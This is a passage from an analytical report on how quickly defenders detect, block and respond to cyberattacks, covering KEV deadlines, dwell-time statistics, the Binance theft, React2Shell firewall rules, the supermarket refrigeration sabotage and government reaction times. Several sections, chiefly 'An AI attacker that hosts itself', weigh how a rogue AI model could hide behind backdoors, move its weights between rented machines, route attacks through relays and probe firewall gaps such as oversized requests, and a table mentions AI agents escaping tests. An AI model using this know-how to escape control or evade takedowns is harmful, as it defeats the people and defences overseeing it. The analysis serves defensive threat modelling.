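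In November 2021, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01 created the KEV catalogue and required US federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in it by a deadline. Agencies had six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before 2021 and normally two weeks for newer ones. The usual deadline for most flaws later became three weeks. The catalogue and its deadlines are only advice for other organisations.

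In September 2023, CISA reported that the share of KEV flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent among federal agencies and by 31 percent among the local governments and critical infrastructure operators it also scans. On average, agencies fixed KEV flaws 9 days sooner than other flaws, or 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems.

The second group is a rough control, because it saw the same catalogue but was not bound by it. Publishing the catalogue may account for some of the 31 percent, and the obligation for much of the difference between 31 and 72 percent. But the directive also brought reporting requirements and central monitoring that local governments did not have, and CISA was assessing its own policy. The outside organisations had volunteered for CISA's scans, so they were probably more concerned about security than most, which would make the effect of the obligation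 look smaller.

Bitsight's 2024 study, conducted outside the government, found that federal agencies were 56 percent more likely than other organisations to fix a KEV flaw by CISA's deadline. Organisations as a whole met the deadline for only about 40 percent of these flaws. If the rate for organisations outside the government was close to that, agencies met the deadline for a little over 60 percent of the flaws and missed it for more than a third, even though the deadlines were legally binding on them.

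A deadline also starts only when CISA lists the flaw. In the year to October 2025, organisations had already fixed 12 percent of KEV cases before the listing, down from 17 percent the year before. Abbasi credits these early fixes to organisations that predict which flaws attackers will use. Some organisations surely do, but one that installs every Windows update each month would get the same result without predicting anything.

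The directive had a large effect for a measure that provided no new technology. It got agencies to fix a few hundred flaws first, which works best while the list stays short. The three-day deadline that followed in June 2026 is much more demanding, since at the pace Qualys measured, more than half of all cases are still open a week after detection.

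## How long intruders go unnoticed

A patch closes the way in, but it doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Until somebody notices the intruder, defenders have nothing to study and can't begin the rest of the response, so even a frozen attacker's methods keep working.

Dwell time is the number of days between a break-in and its detection. The longest-running series comes from Mandiant, which since 2011 has published a yearly median for the break-ins it investigates.

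### From 416 days to 14

The figures below for 2011 come from Mandiant's *M-Trends*, those for 2020 from RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*, those for 2022 and 2023 from Kutscher's *M-Trends 2024* (2024), and those for the last two years from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

| Period | Median dwell time | Victim found the intrusion itself |
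|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% |
| Year to September 2020 | 24 days | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

Most of the fall came before 2020, and the median has risen since 2023. The early and late figures also cover different mixes of intruders. The 2011 report drew mainly on organised crime and economic espionage, while the recent data include many ransomware attacks, which are discovered quickly. The 2025 median for espionage alone was 122 days. If most of the 2011 cases resembled these espionage cases, dwell time has fallen by about 70 percent rather than 97 percent.

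The global median can also fall while a regional median rises. In 2023, the global median fell from 16 days to 10 and the median for Asia and the Pacific fell from 33 to 9, but the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 20 to 22, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Mandiant report finds surprising fall in time to detect cyber intrusions* (2024).

Other companies reported shorter times for 2024 than Mandiant's median of 11 days. Sophos (2025) reported 2 days, and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported 7, down from 26.5 in 2021. Each company sees only the intrusions its own customers discover and bring to it, so the differences are weak evidence of who is better at detection.

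In 2025, the victim's own staff found the first evidence in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases. Outsiders, such as the police or a security company, told the victim in 34 percent, and the attackers themselves did in the other 14 percent. The year before, the shares were 43, 43 and 14 percent. Kutscher takes the change as a sign that organisations can see more of what happens on their networks. But victims found a larger share themselves in 2020 than in 2025, and the share also depends on how many warnings outsiders give. If the police warned twice as many victims, the share that victims found themselves would fall even if every company's own detection stayed the same.

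In 2025, victims who found the intruder themselves took about 9 days, while intrusions revealed by an outside warning took a median of 25 days to come to light, according to Help Net Security. Companies quickly find the intruders who are easiest to notice and leave the stealthier ones for outsiders to discover, so the longer median doesn't mean that outsiders are slow.

The trend in how long intruders go unnoticed before an outside warning is unclear. The figure for 2025 is 25 days. Help Net Security gives 11 days for 2024, which would mean the time more than doubled, but Kutscher's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) gives 26 days for 2024. The 11-day figure probably includes cases in which the attackers themselves contacted the victim, which had a median of 5 days. If the 2025 figure excludes those cases, the time hardly changed.

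### How ransomware lowers the median

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money, so they have to make themselves known. In 44 percent of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers. Dwell time in these cases is short because the attackers succeeded and then announced themselves. SecurityWeek raised this objection to Mandiant's claim that the 10-day median for 2023 showed a significant improvement in security.

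An increase in ransomware can therefore lower the median without anyone getting better at finding intruders. In the 2020 data, ransomware cases had a median of 5 days and all other cases a median of 45, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every ransomware case lasts exactly 5 days and that the other cases are spread evenly between 0 and 90 days. If R of 100 cases involve ransomware, the overall median M is the day by which 50 cases have come to light:

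R + (100 − R) × M / 90 = 50

| Ransomware cases out of 100 | Overall median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 days |
| 14 | 38 days |
| 25 | 30 days |
| 40 | 15 days |

Ransomware rose from 14 to 25 percent of Mandiant's investigations between 2019 and 2020. In the example, this increase lowers the median by 8 days. The real median fell by 32 days, from 56 to 24, so the larger share of ransomware probably explains only part of the drop. Better detection may explain some of the rest, and ransomware gangs finishing sooner may also have contributed.

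The same reasoning applies to 2023, when the ransomware share rose from 18 to 23 percent and the median dwell time fell by 6 days. If the other cases are again spread evenly, with their range adjusted to match the 2022 median, the larger share accounts for less than 2 of those days, though SiliconANGLE describes it as the likely reason for the drop.

By 2025, ransomware had fallen to 13 percent of Mandiant's cases, which would have raised the median even if organisations were detecting each kind of intruder as quickly as before. The earlier fall to 10 days and the later rise to 14 are therefore weak evidence of whether defenders were getting better or worse. A median for each type of attack would be more informative than the overall figure.

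### Spies, false employees and BRICKSTORM

Mandiant attributes the rise in 2025 largely to two groups that try to stay hidden, spies and North Korean IT workers. The median dwell time was 122 days for each group. The IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs and earn money for their government. They get access by being hired, so no patch would keep them out. Several went undetected for more than a year.

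Some spies stay even longer by hiding in network equipment. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder a hidden way to return. Intrusions that involved it lasted an average of 393 days before detection. (This is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with the 122-day medians.)

Routers and remote-access gateways make good hiding places because they usually can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors a computer for suspicious behaviour. They also carry a lot of traffic, and many have a built-in function for recording it. The function is meant for diagnosing faults, but intruders use it to collect unencrypted passwords. Kutscher explains that spies can gather intelligence this way without touching the laptops and servers where defenders normally look for them.

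Organisations often keep logs, the records of what happened on their systems, for only 90 days. In an intrusion that lasted 393 days, such logs would cover only the last 90. Investigators might then be unable to tell how the intruder got in, so they couldn't be sure they had blocked that route. They also couldn't establish what the intruder took during the first ten months. Mandiant warns that the victim may have to assume the worst and announce a larger theft than took place.

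Short logs probably also make dwell times look shorter than they were. An investigator can date a break-in only from the earliest surviving trace. If the logs go back only 90 days and the entry left no other evidence, an intrusion that began 300 days ago could look as if it began 90 days ago.

Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. A year is shorter than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, but it may cover most of them if a few very long ones raise the average. Keeping logs longer doesn't help if the intruder can delete them, so Mandiant also advises sending copies to a central store immediately.

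These cases matter more to the frozen-model argument than the 14-day median does. A model that installed a backdoor like BRICKSTORM on the right device might not need a new method for a year, as long as what it did with the access didn't give it away.

### How fast intruders work

While spies try to stay longer, criminals have become faster at handing off access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which carries out the main attack. The median time from the break-in to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

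The main reason is that the first group, which used to offer its access for sale on underground forums, now often installs the second group's malicious software during the break-in itself. The 22 seconds therefore measure how soon the second group has access, which it may not use until later. In one case in 2025, a victim's computer picked up a malicious program called FAKEUPDATES from a website. About 70 minutes later, a second group began working on the network by hand. It then destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware.

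Hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4 percent in 2022, so the 22-second figure doesn't describe intrusions in general. Hand-offs matter most for ransomware. In 30 percent of the ransomware cases, attackers got in through an earlier break-in, twice the share in 2024. Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since cleaning one machine is much easier than recovering from what may follow. This is difficult for a large company, which gets many such alerts, most of which won't lead to anything serious.

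Mandiant's red teams, which attack a client's systems at the client's request, needed an average of 5 to 7 days to reach their goals in 2023. SecurityWeek compared this with the 10-day median dwell time and concluded that real attackers were likely to succeed before anyone detected them.

The comparison is rough. Red teams are skilled and start with a clear goal, and they don't have to sell data or launder money afterwards. Some real intruders reach their goal on the second day and then stay for months, so their long dwell times don't measure how fast they worked. Still, even the victims who found the intruder themselves in 2025 took a median of 9 days, which would have been too late to stop a typical red team.

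### From detection to recovery

Detection gives defenders only a first sign that something is wrong. They then have to triage the alert and find every machine and account the intruder has reached (scoping). After that, they have to cut the intruder off from those systems (containment), remove every backdoor and replace every stolen password (eviction), and get the organisation working normally again (recovery).

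Finding intruders sooner doesn't necessarily get rid of them sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* reports the security company Trustwave's finding that median dwell time, the time from intrusion to detection, fell from 80.5 days in 2015 to 49 in 2016, but the time from intrusion to containment barely changed. Victims apparently took longer to contain intruders after detecting them, which used up most of the time saved. The data are ten years old, but they show why dwell time alone is a poor measure of how quickly defenders respond.

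Working out which machines an intruder has used can take a long time because many of them contain no malicious software. In every case Mandiant investigated in 2011, the attackers had used valid login details, which let them open files on a machine without installing anything.

| Victim | Systems in total | Systems the intruder had reached | Those with malicious software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 30,000 | 63 | 12 |
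| Financial company | More than 50,000 | 453 | 241 |
| Defence company | 6,000 | 102 | 56 |

If the technology company had searched only for malicious software, it would have missed 51 of the 63 systems. The investigators found these 51 from small traces, such as scripts the attackers had left behind and records of remote logins. Any system the investigators missed could have let the attackers back in.

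Containing an intrusion too early can also leave the attacker with access. Some backdoors send no traffic until the attacker connects to them. If defenders block the one connection they can see, the attacker learns that they are watching and can switch to a backdoor they haven't found. Waiting until they know the full extent of the intrusion avoids this but gives the attacker more time to steal data. Defenders can't wait if the attacker is about to encrypt the whole network.

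Ransomware gangs now also try to prevent recovery. Help Net Security describes one case in which attackers took over the servers that managed a victim's backups, then deleted millions of items from cloud storage and dozens of local backups. Others changed the passwords to administrator accounts, including emergency ones, so defenders couldn't log in. Some attack the hypervisor, the software that lets one physical machine run many virtual servers, because encrypting its storage disables all those servers at once.

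Recovery can be slow even without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's customers found after its faulty update in July 2024. It is much harder for an organisation that has lost its backups and can't trust its own administrator accounts.

### Constant monitoring and AI

Some companies pay for managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside team watches their machines around the clock with software that collects suspicious events and can block some of them automatically. Sophos handles MDR customers as well as companies that call for help only after an attack. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* gives the median time intruders went unnoticed in each group.

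| Sophos cases, median dwell time | Called for help after an attack | Monitored constantly |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 4 days | 3 days |
| Other intrusions | 11.5 days | 1 day |

Monitoring makes little difference to dwell time for ransomware, presumably because the attackers soon reveal themselves anyway. It appears to make a large difference for quieter intrusions, but part of that difference comes from which cases enter the data. A monitoring team records small break-ins that it stops on the first day, whereas a company without monitoring might never notice them or call anyone about them. Sophos also has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells the monitoring.

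Sophos's headline median of 2 days also depends on the mix of cases counted. Across all the companies that called for help, the median was 7 days. Adding the monitored customers lowers it to 2 without shortening any individual case.

Faster detection by AI is useful only if the steps that follow also work. In the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, those steps failed for a small model that was quick but locked itself out. A useful test of AI-assisted detection would therefore also measure the time to containment and count the false alarms that people had to check.

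The kind of detection also matters against a frozen attacker. Many tools search for fixed signs of a known intruder, such as its internet address or the exact contents of a malicious file. Kutscher argues that these signs are no longer enough, because attackers change them quickly, and recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead. A frozen model could change its addresses and rewrite its files as easily as a human attacker. Changing its behaviour, such as the order in which it explores a network, might be harder, especially without evidence of which behaviour exposed it. However, intruders who use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools can look much like staff.

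### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The dates and times below come mainly from AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026).

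| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | A developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloads a tampered tool; Binance detects it, replaces the computer and changes the login details |
| September | A second engineer downloads malicious code during a fake job interview |
| 20 October | The attackers use that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers |
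| 29 October, shortly after 20:00 | The theft begins, and 233 million units of the currency XRP leave in four minutes |
| About 20 minutes later | Most of the money is gone |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer takes place |
| 3 November | Binance publishes its report on the campaign |

The dwell time depends on which of these events counts as the break-in. It is more than four months if counted from June, but Binance noticed that infection and dealt with it. It is between four and eight weeks if counted from the September interview. The attackers controlled the wallet developers' machines for only 9 days before the theft, so a company that detected intruders in the median time Mandiant reports for internal detection would have found them on the day of the theft.

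The June infection was successfully cleaned up, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team and what their roles were, which replacing a computer couldn't undo. In October, one of the two machines they took over apparently belonged to the same developer.

Binance's security software missed the September infection, and the attackers removed traces of how they had got in, according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). The company says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts during the year.

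Once the theft began, the main problem was stopping it rather than detecting it. An internal alert about large transfers prompted an investigation, but 1.4 billion dollars in bitcoin left after that. Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers continued because the attackers could send commands to the system that authorises payments. Staff had to work out how to revoke those permissions during the theft, and Binance says it lost valuable time as a result. In Schwartau's formula, Binance's protection time was about 20 minutes for most of the money, and its reaction time was almost four hours. A procedure written and rehearsed beforehand might have saved some of the money, but only if staff could have carried it out within minutes.

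Outside companies limited the damage. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze coins remotely, and Binance reports that about 2.85 billion dollars, or 45 percent of the total, was frozen. Nobody can do this with bitcoin or ether, and the analysis firm TRM Labs estimated that about 2.4 billion dollars in those two currencies could not be frozen.

Much of the campaign would have been possible for an attacker that couldn't learn new methods. Security experts had warned about fake job interviews for years. The attackers had to adapt to what they found out about Binance's staff and payment system, but a frozen model could keep this information in its notes. It would have had several weeks to study the company from inside before it needed to do anything that set off an alarm.

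Understanding the attack took longer than the theft. Within hours, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that one engineer's compromised laptop might be the cause. Later on 30 October, the company said it had found other points of entry. Four days later, it published its account of the months of preparation behind the attack.

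## How fast warnings and blocks spread

A victim who understands an attack can help other organisations avoid it, but this takes three steps. First, the victim or its security company reports what happened. Then somebody turns the report into something a machine or an administrator can act on, such as a catalogue entry, a list of addresses to block, or a rule that recognises the attacker's requests. Finally, whoever controls the other systems has to change them. This last step can take about a minute if one company controls the systems, but if thousands of owners each have to act, some never will.

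### How long CISA takes to list an exploited flaw

Rapid7's *Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026) measures the time between the publication of a flaw's CVE record and the flaw's addition to the KEV catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5.

These figures measure the time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA. Before CISA lists a flaw, an attacker has to use it, somebody has to notice, the evidence has to reach CISA, and CISA has to accept it. If attackers struck two days after publication in both years, and the remaining steps took 6.5 days in the first year and 3 in the second, the total would fall from 8.5 days to 5 although the attackers were no faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) makes the common mistake of presenting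 the figures as a measure of attackers' speed.

A listing may also have to wait for a fix. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), CISA lists a flaw only when there is clear evidence of attacks and clear guidance on what to do about it, usually a patch. CISA listed PHP2Shell five days after publication, the median for 2025, but nine days after a honeypot received the first known attempt to exploit it.

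Other companies have measured similar delays. The figures below include some from Tenable (October 2025) and VulnCheck (2026), which both also keep their own lists of exploited flaws.

| What the clock measures | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| CVE publication to CISA's list, 2024 (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 61.0 days |
| CVE publication to CISA's list, 2025 (Rapid7) | 5.0 days | 28.5 days |
| Disclosure to CISA's list (Tenable) | 10 days | 50 days |
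| Disclosure to Tenable's list (Tenable) | 5 days | 42 days |
| CVE publication to VulnCheck's list, 2025 (VulnCheck) | 120 days | Not given |
| CVE publication to VulnCheck's list, first half of 2026 (VulnCheck) | 80 days | Not given |

VulnCheck's medians are probably so much longer because it counts every flaw it added in the period, however old, while Rapid7 concentrates on newly disclosed ones. Old flaws can greatly lengthen the measured delay. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) notes that CISA added the flaw behind the Conficker worm in May 2026, more than 17 years after the flaw was published. Barracuda separates such cases from new flaws because they don't show how fast CISA reacts to current attacks. But if Rapid7's 2025 figures cover only flaws published that year, censoring makes them too low, as it did Mandiant's latest averages.

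VulnCheck, which sells this kind of information, also compared its list with CISA's. For 376 flaws on both lists, CISA's entry came a median of 3 days and a mean of 28 days after VulnCheck's. VulnCheck listed 254 of them first. The averages imply that both lists added the other 122 on the same day, so CISA was never first. VulnCheck probably copies CISA's entries on the day they appear. If so, the comparison could not have shown CISA ahead.

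Official lists can also repeat one another. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that 99.8 percent of the exploited flaws recorded in the European Union's vulnerability database were also in CISA's catalogue, so a European organisation that already follows CISA's catalogue gets almost no extra warnings from the EU database. Errors in the lists can hide delays. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* reports that 11 percent of the listings in one catalogue were dated to the moment the flaw was published, which would make the delay between publication and listing appear to be zero.

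The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) could provide an earlier warning by estimating the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw. However, in *Certifying Ghosts*, 42 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day had a score below 10 percent. An organisation that waited for a high score would have missed many of the fastest attacks.

### React2Shell and the rules released before disclosure

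A network provider can sometimes block an attack before the public knows about the flaw it exploits. Meta created React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React to Meta, according to Miggo's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*. The flaw, soon known as React2Shell, let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server with a single request and no password. It received the maximum severity score of 10.

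Vercel, the company that maintains Next.js, began coordinating a response within hours. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* describes four days of private work with cloud providers and other companies before the React team published the flaw and its patch on 3 December. Vercel's chief technology officer, Talha Tariq, relied on personal contacts at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He told CyberScoop that the industry needed a more sustainable way to coordinate responses.

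Some of those companies run web application firewalls (WAFs), which check each request to a website and block any that match their rules. Cloudflare (2025) activated its React2Shell rules at 17:00 GMT on 2 December, about three days after Davidson's report and a day before disclosure. Akamai, another large provider, followed on 3 December. Cloudflare's rule at first had a general description that didn't mention React, according to its *WAF Release* (2025). A more specific one could have tipped off attackers. The company added the CVE number only after disclosure.

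Cloudflare saw no attempts to use the flaw between releasing its rules and the announcement, but scanning and attacks began within hours of the announcement. The first working public exploit appeared about 30 hours after disclosure, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), the finder's website. By then, Cloudflare's rules had been running for about two days.

Customers didn't need to install anything, but their websites' traffic had to pass through Cloudflare. The rules were on by default for free accounts, while Cloudflare told paying customers to check that the relevant setting was on. Some hosting companies also changed how their servers ran React, which protected sites that still had a vulnerable version. Scans that looked only for vulnerable versions would therefore have overstated how many sites attackers could break into.

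Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the company's rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December. Many were probably tests by security researchers, because several of the most common labels on the requests belonged to Assetnote, whose scanner looks for unpatched sites. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 had confirmed attacks on more than 60 organisations by mid-December. Neither number measures how many break-ins the rules prevented, because nobody knows which blocked requests would have worked.

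### Why a rule can miss the next attempt

A web application firewall (WAF) has to allow or block a request without exact information about how the server behind it will interpret the contents. Hacktron, a company whose researchers looked for ways around Vercel's firewall, explains that malicious requests get through when the firewall and the programs behind it interpret them differently.

A large request can create such a gap. Cloudflare's WAF normally examined up to 128 kilobytes of a request, while Next.js accepted up to 1 megabyte by default. If an attacker puts 200 kilobytes of meaningless text before the malicious code, a firewall with a 128-kilobyte limit misses it, but the server reads the whole request and runs the code. Miggo reports that attackers soon used this trick against the rules of several major providers.

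Cloudflare decided to raise its limit to 1 megabyte. On 5 December, as part of that work, its engineers switched off an internal testing tool, which triggered an old programming error. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change spread through the entire network in about a minute, and websites representing 28 percent of the company's traffic began returning errors. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident two minutes later. The company finished undoing the change at 09:12, 25 minutes after the outage began.

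This accident shows roughly how quickly a provider can change its whole network. If the React2Shell rules spread at a similar speed, nearly all of the three days before they took effect went into analysing the flaw, writing the rules and coordinating with others. A mistake can spread just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. After a longer outage in November, Cloudflare was already planning to release such changes in stages.

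Vercel offered researchers 50,000 dollars for each verified way around its WAF. The 116 who took part found 20, which means the rules had at least 20 holes when the challenge began. Vercel released 20 updates in 48 hours, according to its *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025). That is one every 2.4 hours on average, far faster than patching schedules. A frozen model could look for such holes by trial and error, keeping notes on which requests got through, although each failed attempt would give the defenders something to study.

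Rules can also block attacks they weren't written for. When the makers of React and Next.js disclosed a new group of flaws in May 2026, some of Cloudflare's rules for earlier flaws already covered part of the group, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). An old rule may therefore block an attack on a new flaw if the attack looks enough like earlier ones.

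Defenders can also detect an attack without a rule specific to it. On 24 September 2026, someone tried to exploit an undisclosed flaw in Citrix's NetScaler Gateway, a remote-access product. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* reports that the company's system labelled the activity malicious before a rule for the flaw existed. But the target was a honeypot, so almost any contact with it was suspicious. The same request would be harder to pick out on a real gateway, which thousands of employees may use every day.

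### The supermarket fridges

No central provider could protect the refrigeration systems that attackers sabotaged across Europe in October and November 2026. On the night of 11 October, somebody switched fridges and freezers in about 700 French supermarkets to defrost mode. In one shop near Bordeaux, the defrosting lasted eight hours and raised the temperature to around 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026).

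The next day, the French government's incident response team, CERT-FR, published the alert *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026). The team told owners of two series of controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss to disconnect them from the internet or restrict access to them.

Many StoreView panels, which are used to control Danfoss controllers, became unreachable within two days of the alert. Poireault (2026), in *France*, reports that the scanning company Censys could reach 1,825 of these panels in France on 11 October, 1,781 on 12 October, the day of the alert, and 537 on 14 October. The number fell by 71 percent in three days, almost all of it after the alert.

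Censys concluded that owners of the panels were "simply taking them off the internet" rather than patching them. Patching would have raised the share of panels with a fixed version, but the patched and unpatched groups both shrank by about 70 percent. Danfoss had released patches for three serious flaws in March and August 2025, but 74 percent of the French panels still lacked at least one of them on the day of the attack. Most owners disconnected their panels within days, after ignoring the patches for more than a year.

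Disconnecting the panels also worked without a full understanding of the attack. Security researchers still disagree about whether the attackers exploited the unpatched flaws or just used the manufacturer's default passwords, but taking a panel off the internet blocks both routes.

The response was much weaker abroad. Censys had found 2,991 panels worldwide on 11 October, so 1,166 were outside France. Three days later the count outside France was 966, a fall of 17 percent. (Poireault's article reverses these two counts, which doesn't fit the world total.) The French cybersecurity agency had said on the first day that it was coordinating with other European countries (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*).

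Three weeks later, on the night of 1 November, attackers hit shops in Belgium, Sweden and several other countries in the same way. Zorz (2026), in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, quotes a Belgian news agency's report that the mechanism was "exactly the same" as in France. An attacker that could not learn anything between the two waves would have carried out the second just as well.

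The warning had helped some owners. A Belgian company that installs refrigeration systems told the agency that most of its customers had switched to a secure connection after the French attack. The Swedish supermarket chain Ica said the attack affected only a small number of shops whose systems were connected outside its central network. The second wave hit more than 100 shops in at least 10 countries, far fewer than the first. Warnings may have contributed, but fewer panels were exposed outside France to begin with.

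Unit 42 also tracked exposed refrigeration devices in France, including those of other manufacturers. IntelFusions' *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks* (2026) reports that Unit 42 found 1,853 in the first half of October, 558 in the second half and 316 in the first six days of November. Unit 42 had less time to find devices in the last period, but the rapid drop followed by a slower one resembles what happened after Heartbleed. More than 5,000 devices from these manufacturers were still exposed across all the countries Unit 42 scanned. Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (2026) warns that such counts are inflated and include honeypots. Researchers have no reason to disconnect their honeypots after an alert, so honeypots probably make up a growing share of the devices still counted.

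The French reaction was unusually quick for industrial equipment. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four kinds of device that attackers had previously targeted. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number reachable from the internet fell by 3 to 31 percent, depending on the device. Owners elsewhere had the same technical information as the French shop owners but less reason to think they would be attacked next. The French owners had just seen food spoil in hundreds of stores, and disconnecting a control panel was a simple precaution.

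### Taking away the attacker's servers

Defenders can also ask a hosting company to shut down a server the attacker rents, have the attacker's domain name cancelled, or get a court order to seize the computers that control a botnet. These measures can interrupt attacks on every target at once, including targets that never received a warning.

Attackers prepare for this by making their servers easy to replace. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16), which claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks without giving proof, runs DDoSia, a tool that volunteers install to help flood websites with traffic. OffSeq's *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks* reports that the tool's control servers are rented machines that often last less than 24 hours, with an average of six active at any time. If each lasted a day, the group would go through about 2,200 a year. A complaint that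 took two days to process would usually take effect after the server was gone. The group replaces servers on purpose to avoid detection, so their short lifetimes don't measure how fast defenders work.

A botnet is harder to replace than a few rented servers because the attacker has to hijack many devices. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Some of the botnets' attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second, a record, according to the US Justice Department's announcement in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. US authorities targeted the systems that controlled the botnets, while Canadian and German authorities targeted the people who ran them. Seizing control systems doesn't repair the hijacked devices, so someone else may be able to take them over. Arresting the operators can prevent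 them from rebuilding, but that isn't possible if the operator is an AI.

### An AI attacker that hosts itself

An AI model running on rented or stolen machines would face all of these measures. It would need computers much more powerful than DDoSia's control servers, because a large model requires many specialised chips. Such machines cost more, fewer places rent them out, and their owners are more likely to notice unauthorised use.

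Moving the model to a new machine would be comparatively easy. If its weights take up 500 gigabytes, copying them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 67 minutes. A provider that shuts down a server a day after receiving a complaint would be too slow to stop the model if it had another machine to move to. It could also send its attacks through cheap relay servers like DDoSia's, so shutting down a relay would leave the model running.

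Attackers are already trying to break into the kind of system such a model would need. The collection of security bulletins that includes Duncan's *Macfinger ClickFix campaign sends DownTheDRAIN infostealer for macOS* also describes attempts to exploit a flaw in GPUStack, a program that manages groups of AI chips. The flaw lets an attacker get past the login by forging part of a request. The developers released a fixed version at the end of June 2026, and the flaw became public a month later, but it didn't get a CVE number until 4 November. Organisations that rely on CVE records to warn them could have been exposed for three months without knowing it.

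Running many copies would protect the model against the loss of any one machine, but less well against a new blocking rule, because copies of a frozen model all start with the same methods. If one copy uses an exploit against a site behind a large provider and the provider recognises it, the provider could block that exploit for every other copy across its network. The copies could try variations, as Vercel's researchers did, or look for targets that no provider protects. Three weeks after the French alert, the supermarket attackers still found enough unprotected targets to use the same method again.

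## How long governments take to respond

The French alert about the supermarket fridges was only advice, and most owners outside France left their panels online. Governments can also order people to act, which reaches owners who would ignore a warning. The reaction lag, meaning the time from an incident or warning to a government measure that takes effect, has four steps:

1. Officials learn of the incident and what caused it.
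2. They find a law that lets them act, or get a new one passed.
3. They write and issue the measure.
4. The people and organisations it covers comply.

The table gives dates for these steps in nine cases. The last two are EU laws, and their totals count from the European Commission's proposal, so they leave out any time before it.

| Starting point | Legal authority | Measure | Compliance due | Total |
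|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds break-ins become public, 13 December 2020 | Law of 2015 | CISA emergency directive, 13 December | 14 December | 1 day |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch, 9 June 2026 | Law of 2018 | Export-control order, 12 June | Same day | 3 days |
| First known PHP2Shell attempt, 17 October 2026 | Law of 2014 | CISA listing, 26 October | 29 October | 12 days |
| Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | Law of 1991 | Ruling on AI voices, 8 February | Same day | 18 days |
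| Claude Mythos Preview launches, April 2026 | Law of 2014 | CISA directive, 10 June | 7 December | 8 months |
| AI agents escape from tests, summer 2026 | EU AI Act, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | None yet; investigations planned | – | About 5 months so far |
| Colonial Pipeline attack, 7 May 2021 | New law (CIRCIA), 15 March 2022 | Rule proposed April 2024; final version due October 2025, postponed to May 2026 | After the final rule | At least 5 years |
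| NIS2 proposal, 16 December 2020 | Adopted 14 December 2022 | National laws, due 17 October 2024 | Varies by country | Almost 4 years or more |
| Cyber Resilience Act proposal, 15 September 2022 | Adopted 23 October 2024 | Same law | September 2026 and December 2027 | 4 to 5 years |

### Why existing authority matters

The Colonial Pipeline attack led to both a fast response and a slow one. In May 2021, ransomware caused the company to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipelines as well as airports, could already issue emergency directives under a 2001 law. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered the operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours.

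Congress needed a new law to get similar reports from the rest of the country's critical infrastructure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) took ten months to pass, and it left the details to a rule that CISA proposed in April 2024. The law required a final rule by October 2025, but the government postponed it to May 2026, five years after the attack.

Some of this difference comes from scope. TSA's order covered about 100 pipeline operators, while CISA estimated that its rule would cover more than 316,000 organisations, from hospitals to water companies.

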